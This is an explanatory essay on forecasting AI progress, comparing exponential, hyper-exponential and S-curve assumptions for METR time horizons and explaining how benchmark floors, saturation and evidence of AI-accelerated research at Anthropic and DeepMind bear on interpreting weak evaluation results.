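# Exponential and hyper-exponential growth assumptions in AI, and how to weigh them against disappointing evaluation results

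## The question and the measurements behind it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a growth curve. A forecaster plots the scores of successive AI models on a test against the models' release dates, fits a curve to the points and extends it. The curve's value at a new model's release date is the trend forecast. Many forecasters assume that the curve is exponential, and some assume that it grows faster than that.

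Eventually, a new model will score below its trend forecast. The trend may be wrong because progress has slowed, or the score may be misleading because, for example, the test was too hard to tell models apart or the testers set the model up badly. The forecaster has to decide how much to revise the forecast. It would be a mistake to drop a sound trend over a single noisy result, or to explain away every bad result so that nothing could ever count against the trend. The second mistake is harder to notice because each excuse may be reasonable on its own.

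OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off an argument of this kind. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, had measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted the figure on the forum LessWrong. At 2 hours 17 minutes, it was a record, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model. A commenter nonetheless saw strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from that spring. The commenter was looking at GPT-5's 80% horizon, which was 25 minutes. The scenario's curve had the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, which would require more than three doublings.

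The researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had also taken seriously the possibility of very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. He concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. GPT-5 was thus ahead of the historical trend but far short of eight hours. METR revised the model's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes in its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, mainly because it had changed the tasks.

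### Four shapes of growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the quantity takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 100 to 200. In hyper-exponential growth (often called "superexponential"), the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so a hyperbolic curve can describe growth only for a while. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off.

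The table gives one invented example of each, in hours. All four start at one hour and double in the first six months.

| Growth | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Hyper-exponential | 1 | 2 | 4.8 | 13 | 45 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 28 | infinite |

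In the hyper-exponential row, the doubling time averages 6 months in the first half-year, then 4.8, 4 and 3.4 months in the next three. In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before: 6 months, then 4.5, then 3.4. Infinitely many such doublings would take 24 months in total.

After a year, the four curves still lie between 3.6 and 5.3 hours, so a forecaster with one year of imperfect measurements could hardly tell them apart. A year later, one curve is flattening out and another no longer has a finite value.

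On an ordinary scale, the exponential and the two faster curves look alike, nearly flat and then nearly vertical. The differences are easier to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. In doublings from the start, the exponential row is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, a straight line. The hyper-exponential row is 0, 1, 2.25, 3.75, 5.5, which bends upwards, and the S-curve is 0, 1, 1.8, 2.5, 2.9, which bends downwards.

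Doublings are also the natural unit for a miss, the gap between a result and its trend forecast. If the forecast was eight hours and the model reaches four, the miss is one doubling. With a doubling time of six months, that puts the model six months behind the trend. Hours are a much less useful unit, because a four-hour miss is large when the forecast is eight hours but small when it is eighty.

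### How METR measures a time horizon

METR published its method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The method starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of which a program can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, at eight hours, is to write custom code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

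METR then times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow attempt distorts it less than an ordinary average.) The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no human timing. The people timed are new to the projects they work on. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on some of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and may take far less for somebody who knows the project.

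Each model then attempts each task about eight times, using a program called a scaffold that lets it run commands and use tools. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. METR uses a logistic curve, which slopes smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

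p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. Fitting sets h and β so that the curve matches the recorded passes and fails as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

For example, a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 has a 50% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task. Its chance rises to 65% for a one-hour task and 77% for a half-hour task, and falls to 35% for a four-hour task and 14% for a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%, is about 24 minutes, or a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and had almost the same doubling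 time.

The smooth curve hides differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's measured horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore reflects both which tasks a model can do at all and how reliably it does a given task.

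People misread the time horizon in several ways. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Models can also complete tasks longer than their horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original study but completed several tasks of more than four hours. A two-hour horizon on these tasks also does not apply to all two-hour intellectual work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with quite different horizons.

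The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make clear in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's method does not assume an exponential trend. METR estimates each horizon from passes, fails and human times, and uses release dates only when it plots the results. Its curve does assume that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it mostly holds, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are scarcely harder. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. Counting doublings is convenient, but it is misleading in that range.

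Forecasters also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index does not tie ability to an external measure such as human working time, so it can include many more tests, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

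### How the measured doubling time has changed

METR's chart became famous for its estimate that AI models' time horizons double about every seven months. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days by fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the time horizons of twelve frontier models (the most capable of their day). They already suspected a faster pace since 2024 because o3 lay clearly above the line.

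In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a much shorter doubling time, 131 days. The drop from seven months comes partly from the choice of period and partly from changes to the tasks, so it isn't all acceleration. The seven-month figure describes models since 2019, whereas the 131-day figure describes models since 2023, for which the original tasks already gave 165 days. METR then enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15 flawed ones, and it revised 53 others. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only five of those 31.

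The new suite lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of some recent ones, which made the trend steeper. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55%. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models to calculate this.

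By spring 2026, the suite was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A harder suite followed in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended work, some of which depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially on the updated chart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's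 tests of public models and found the models' abilities increasingly hard to measure.

The estimated rate of recent growth depends heavily on where the fitted line begins. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, but only 89 days for models since 2024. Changing the starting date affects the estimate about as much as changing the tasks does. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans seems to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis with several treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, although the horizons of individual models changed a good deal more.

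These estimates lead to very different forecasts. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 in a year, one of 131 days by about 7, and one of 89 days by about 17. Late in 2025, the leading model on METR's tasks was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, rounds to five hours. A year later, the horizon would be about 18 hours with the 196-day doubling time and about 34 with the 131-day one. A model that scored 25 hours at that date would be nearly half a doubling above the first forecast and about as far below the second.

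## What each growth assumption predicts for the coming months, and the reasons for holding it

The forecasts of 18 and 34 hours for a model released a year after Claude Opus 4.5 both assume exponential growth. They differ only in the doubling time. With a constant doubling time of T months and a starting horizon of H₀, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

To get faster growth, a forecaster has to say how the doubling time shrinks. The simplest rule is that each doubling takes a fixed fraction s less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₁ months, the second takes T₁(1 − s), the third takes T₁(1 − s)², and so on. Together, the first n doublings take

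T₁ × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

As n grows, (1 − s)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches but never passes T₁/s, the first doubling time divided by the fraction. The curve ends at that date, and every doubling happens before it.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter, so the next three take 3.6, 3.24 and 2.9 months. The end date is 4/0.1, or month 40. Until then, the number of doublings after t months is log(1 − t/40) / log(0.9). The table compares this curve with plain exponential growth at one doubling every 4 months. The first two columns of figures are multiples of the starting horizon.

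| Month | Exponential | Shrinking doubling time | Ratio of the two | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 23 | 51 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

Under this rule the doubling time is always a tenth of the time left. A doubling that starts in month 20 takes two months, and one that starts in month 36 takes 12 days.

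The gap at month 12 is smaller than the 0.6 doublings that GPT-5 gained when METR changed its tasks. A forecaster who sees a year of results on the exponential line therefore learns rather little about whether growth is hyper-exponential.

The hyper-exponential curve also predicts higher scores, so a low score counts against it more. Suppose the starting horizon is 2 hours and a model released in month 18 reaches 32 hours. If the exponential forecast for that month was 45 hours, the model falls half a doubling short. If the hyper-exponential forecast was 102 hours, it falls 1.7 doublings short. Someone who assumes that growth is speeding up therefore has more to explain after a weak result, and the assumption gives them no reason to dismiss that result as a fluke.

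A forecaster can avoid this by assuming that growth stays exponential up to some point and speeds up afterwards. Until that point the curve makes the same predictions as an exponential, so no result before then can count against the later speed-up. An *AI 2027* author said that their published model included this option, but called it fairly ad hoc and thought they might drop it. Unless there are good reasons to expect the later speed-up, assuming one is just an excuse.

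### Growth that follows its inputs

A simple argument for plain exponential growth is that the inputs to AI have grown exponentially for a decade. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, multiplies the growth rates of three of them. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is a little over 11, which the paper rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

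Tenfold growth in inputs need not mean exponential growth in abilities. Progress is exponential if ability rises in proportion to effective compute, but only linear if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues leave open which it will be. Time horizons have so far looked more like exponential growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites work by Whitfill and colleagues in which computing power historically grew three- to fourfold a year and time horizons grew at about the same rate.

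A trend that depends on inputs lasts only as long as the inputs keep growing. According to the post, buying chips at the historical pace would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. If AI companies have not reached human-level AI by then, they face many years of smaller gains in efficiency.

The post's other reason for a slowdown applies much sooner. Its author put the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, half the earlier seven, and suspected that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies at first used little computing power for it, so they could increase that amount far faster than their total computing power. They can do so only until reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of the total, and the author doubted that this would take much more than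 a year. The author's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to a seven-month doubling time.

After twelve months of such a slowdown, a model would fall short of its trend forecast by 1.7 doublings, over four times the gap in the table between the exponential and the faster curve. A year of results would therefore reveal a halving of the pace much more clearly than a gradual acceleration.

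The one-off argument has a weakness, which the post's author partly concedes. If companies found one method that raised abilities cheaply, they may find others, and several one-off gains in a row would look just like a trend. Genewein and colleagues also think compute could keep growing without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods may reach their limits by then.

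### The infinite-horizon argument

One argument for hyper-exponential growth is purely theoretical. An AI that was better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

On LessWrong, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it was unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a hyper-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons or similar recent measurements. One *AI 2027* author mostly agreed in reply, giving the past data slightly more weight than Hilton did but thinking that it hardly distinguished exponential from hyper-exponential growth. The *AI 2027* forecast had originally given the two equal weight, and the reasons for the hyper-exponential half were conceptual.

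That moved the dispute to what an infinite horizon could mean. METR grades an AI on its absolute success rate, and the fitted curve falls towards zero as tasks get longer. It must pass 50% somewhere, so the horizon is finite. The people METR timed also succeeded less often at longer tasks. *AI 2027* had raised this difficulty in its forecast. In the exchange, one of its authors tentatively suggested that longer tasks are more likely to contain mistakes and ambiguities that nobody could overcome, and that an AI that surpassed people would have an infinite horizon on an ideal set of tasks without such defects.

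Hilton objected that this assumes perfect reliability, which hardly any complex system has. Suppose an AI succeeds at 99% of tasks that would take a person a million years. If a longer task consists of ten of these in a row, the AI's chance of completing all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. That chance drops below half after 69 tasks, so the AI's time horizon would be finite, at about 69 million years. The *AI 2027* author called this the main argument pushing them away from a finite end date, but still found it very odd that an AI at the limits of intelligence should have any task length at which it almost always fails.

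Exponential growth is enough to reach horizons that long. A horizon of 20 hours that doubles every four months reaches a million working years, of 2,000 hours each, in just under nine years. And if superintelligence does require faster-than-exponential growth, that may be a reason to doubt that the present path leads to superintelligence, but it is no reason to expect such growth.

Even if the argument is sound, it is of little use for the coming months. It implies that the trend bends somewhere between today's horizons and infinity, and *AI 2027* says it is unclear how much this reveals about the range it forecasts. A forecaster cannot use the argument to predict a higher score next spring or to dismiss a lower one.

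### Whether long tasks need new skills

Hilton and the *AI 2027* author disagreed most about "meta-skills", general abilities such as long-term planning that let people work on projects of any length. The argument is that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks takes a lot of new skill, but going from one-week to ten-week tasks takes much less, because someone who can run a one-week project already knows most of what a ten-week project requires. If AI skill rises steadily, the horizon then grows slowly at first and much faster later. The *AI 2027* author found it extremely unintuitive that each further doubling should stay as hard as the last, but Hilton didn't accept the argument.

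Human careers give some support to the hyper-exponential assumption. Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, and the trials seem to work. Short tests are a much weaker guide for AI models, which pass many that would predict success in a human applicant and still cannot do most of the jobs. METR's day-long tasks probably resemble work trials more than ordinary days at work, so a model with a one-week horizon on such tasks might still be unable to do a week of real work. By the time models can do real work for weeks at a time, and perhaps chain the weeks together, their measured horizons may already be several months. The acceleration could therefore be real but arrive later than the measured horizon would suggest.

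Hilton has also suggested a simple model of why longer tasks are harder. A long task contains more subtasks, and so a greater chance that one of them is very hard. Suppose that the hardest subtask decides the matter. Treat a task of length t as t random draws of difficulty, and a model with horizon h as having an ability equal to the highest of h draws from the same distribution. The largest of all h + t draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it belongs to the model is

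p = h / (h + t)

This is the logistic curve that METR fits, with a steepness that makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. That ratio is at the edge of the range that Kwa and colleagues measured. With a fixed chance of failure per hour, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon.

In Hilton's model, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, whether the task takes an hour or a year. The model doesn't specify how fast h rises over time, so it cannot rule out hyper-exponential growth, but it does show that METR's results can be explained without meta-skills. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that extra length adds hardly any difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes. The same could be true somewhere among tasks that take several weeks, but METR has too few tasks of that length to tell.

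### AI that speeds up AI research

The third argument for hyper-exponential growth describes a mechanism that observers can check. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, progress feeds on itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with the equation that most models of this loop use:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability drives further gains. Growth is exponential when r is 1, slower than exponential when r is below 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1, which means that A reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, r is only about 1.15, yet A reaches infinity in forty months.

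In several recent models, which borrow from the economics of innovation, r equals 1 + a − b. Here b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and a measures how much research gains from extra researchers, after allowing for the work they duplicate. The formula includes a because more efficient AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.1 and growth is hyperbolic. If b is 0.7, r is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential. Nobody knows a and b precisely enough to tell whether r is above or below 1. Ord also points out that A in these models usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, so the models directly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence.

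Ord's main argument is that hyper-exponential growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, growth is doubly exponential, which means the doubling time halves at regular intervals but never reaches zero. Each round of the feedback loop also takes time, because people or AI systems have to design a model, train it and put it to work. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If training and experiments always take at least a few weeks, that can't happen, however large each improvement is. A period of hyper-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the loop.

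Genewein and colleagues similarly expect friction in finite systems to slow hyperbolic growth, usually long before the end date, and produce an S-curve. They write that it is unknown at what point this would happen in AI research, and they recommend tracking how much of the research AI automates.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed attempt to measure the loop, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. They reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal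 systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published estimate is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

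When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would weaken the finding a good deal, because low early scores would exaggerate later gains and make them look like an acceleration.

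Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR also said that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would like, and the published index figures look more central than they were to the people who did the work.

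Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos, a more capable class of Anthropic model, with no change in pace before or after. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. If there was only a jump, the next models should improve at the old pace from a higher level, whereas a steeper slope means larger gains from every later model.

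Even a clear doubling of the pace would not establish hyper-exponential growth, which requires the doubling time to keep falling. If it fell from four months to two and stayed there, growth would be exponential at a faster rate. METR compared average rates for only two periods, which is not enough to tell whether the rate is still rising.

If growth is hyperbolic, with the doubling time proportional to the time left, as in the worked example, the predicted end date depends heavily on how much growth has sped up. This can be estimated by comparing the average growth rate from March 2024 to October 2025 with the average from then to October 2026. If the second rate is 1.9 times the first, the end date falls about a year after October 2026. If it is 1.5 times the first, the end date is 25 months after October 2026, and if it is 2.8 times, four months. At 1.1, the lowest of METR's alternative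 estimates, it is about twelve years away. The prediction of an end date rests almost entirely on the assumption of hyperbolic growth, and somebody who assumes a single step up in pace gets no end date from the same data.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The loop can explain the acceleration only if AI is causing it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing so much of it to AI.

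Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help from AI a twofold acceleration would require. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, Cotra estimates that algorithmic efficiency has to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues give a similar answer. Doubling the pace means that effective compute grows about 127-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Hardware and spending together still contribute a factor of 3.75, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 34 instead of 3, which is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

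Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance does not provide more of it. In Cotra's simple model, if labour and experiments matter equally, the required gain in labour is the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty, labour would have to increase by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, which means each researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day.

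Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Such self-reports deserve some suspicion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Cotra's ten and METR's 80% could both be right, but if the labour gain is really a factor of three or four, either AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guessed or the acceleration is smaller than twofold.

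Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two. That version described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

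The speed-up came sooner than some had expected. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that models would need horizons of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies, and that such models would arrive in early 2028. That forecast already assumed that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 would continue. If METR is right, the feedback took hold more than a year earlier, with much weaker models.

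### Whether the loop will keep accelerating

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who has helped to build several models of the loop, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards earlier dates for the complete automation of AI research, but changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power.

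Davidson divides the loop into three stages. In the first, more capable models do more research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in labour.

The extra labour then has to produce more research overall, even though experiments still need chips. Some economists think that whichever input grows more slowly will limit overall progress. If a strong form of that view were right, a surge of AI labour without a matching surge in computing power should have achieved little, so a twofold speed-up is evidence against it. Davidson always found it more plausible that a shortage of chips would slow research later, and METR's finding leaves that possibility open. Some algorithms may also be useful only in larger models, so progress on them has to wait for larger training runs. METR saw no bottleneck likely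 to prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts somewhat against both worries. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

In the last stage, the research has to produce more capable models, even as ideas get harder to find. Davidson thinks this stage is slightly stronger than he had believed, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. His view of this stage depends on his view of the first, because someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it by easier progress, and should therefore raise their estimate of how much progress a given research effort produces.

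Growth keeps accelerating only if each pass through the feedback loop produces a larger improvement than the one that started it, which is the condition that r exceeds 1 in Ord's equation. Davidson thinks the current evidence favours acceleration but doesn't settle the question. He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop did not compound. In that case, the trend line would become steeper and then stay straight.

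### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind published a quite different account of its own progress in October 2026. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), the company saw no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

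Cotra's model shows how AI can write most of a company's code while barely affecting the company's index. If AI doubles every researcher's effective labour, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. At the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute then grows only about 19% faster. A change that small would be hard to detect in a few months of benchmark scores. DeepMind's index is therefore good evidence against a twofold acceleration at DeepMind by October, but only weak evidence that the loop had not started there.

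A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links self-improvement to the lab's faster release schedule. More frequent releases do not by themselves mean faster progress, since a lab can release four models with small improvements in the time it once took to release one with a large improvement. Kavukcuoglu gave no new value for the index. Until DeepMind publishes one, forecasters should give more weight to the steady rate measured in October than to his general statement in November.

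## What a low score shows about underlying progress

A time horizon can keep doubling, but most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which has to stay between 0 and 100. Because of that range, if ability improves at a steady pace, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off in an S-shape. A forecaster who forgets this will mistake the slow start for stagnation, the fast middle for a breakthrough, and the leveling off for the end of progress, even though the pace of improvement hasn't changed.

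Item response theory has a standard formula for this. If a question has difficulty b and a model has ability θ, the model's chance p of answering correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

θ and b are measured in logits. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and each additional logit of ability multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that every question on a benchmark is equally hard and that the first model's ability is 5 logits below the questions' difficulty. Suppose also that the best model's ability then rises by one logit every 4 months.

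| Month | Ability minus difficulty, in logits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 8 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 12 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −1 | 27% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 24 | 1 | 73% |
| 28 | 2 | 88% |
| 32 | 3 | 95% |
| 36 | 4 | 98% |

Ability rises by three logits every year, but the score rises by 11 points in the first year, 61 in the second and 25 in the third. Someone who extended the first year's trend in a straight line would expect about 23% at month 24, so the actual score of 73% would look like a sudden acceleration.

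The same arithmetic applies to a trend in time horizons. If β, the steepness of METR's curve, is 0.6, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 logits on any given task. On a benchmark made entirely of 16-hour tasks, a model with a half-hour horizon should score about 5%. Three doublings later, a model with a four-hour horizon should still score only 23%. Someone who trusts the exponential trend should expect these low scores. A low score counts against the trend only if the trend implied a higher score on that test.

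### The floor and saturation

Scores near zero are almost useless for judging the pace of progress. At the pace in the table, a model released two years before the first model listed would have been 11 logits short of a 50% score and would have scored 0.002%. On a test of 100 questions, each of these two models would probably get at most one question right. The chart would look much the same if ability had risen twice as fast over those two years, or not at all.

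This range is the benchmark's floor. It can be above zero, because a model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test will score about 25%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for guessing on one of its benchmarks by subtracting the guessing rate from the score, then dividing by the highest achievable score minus the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 95%, a raw score of 32% becomes 10%.

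At the other end, a saturated benchmark is so easy that it no longer distinguishes good models. In the table, a rise from 95% to 98% represents the same gain in ability as the rise from 27% to 50%, though it looks disappointing after a year in which scores rose by 61 points. Flawed questions can also keep scores below 100%. In an extreme case described in a METR note, if broken tasks held every model to 98%, METR would have to put every model's 99% time horizon at zero.

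METR's suite takes longer to saturate because it mixes tasks of very different lengths, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, a month after its release.

Scores in the middle of the range can also mislead if a benchmark has a large gap in difficulty between its easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are 8 logits harder than the other half. A model that is 3 logits above the easy half scores 48%, and one that is 5 logits above it scores 52%. If models improve by one logit every 4 months, eight months of steady progress raises the score by only four percentage points, because the models already answer nearly all the easy questions correctly and are not yet good enough for the hard ones.

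### Two benchmarks that started near zero

ARC-AGI-2, published in March 2025, is a good test of these ideas because sceptics used it as evidence that progress was slow. It is a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, but early GPT models scored zero, and GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest large model, scored below 1%.

Sceptics argued that the GPT series, despite years of supposedly exponential improvement, could not solve puzzles that almost anybody can. If so, the exponential charts measured narrow skills rather than general intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also improved very fast in the mid-2010s, and nobody now takes its rating as a measure of general intelligence.

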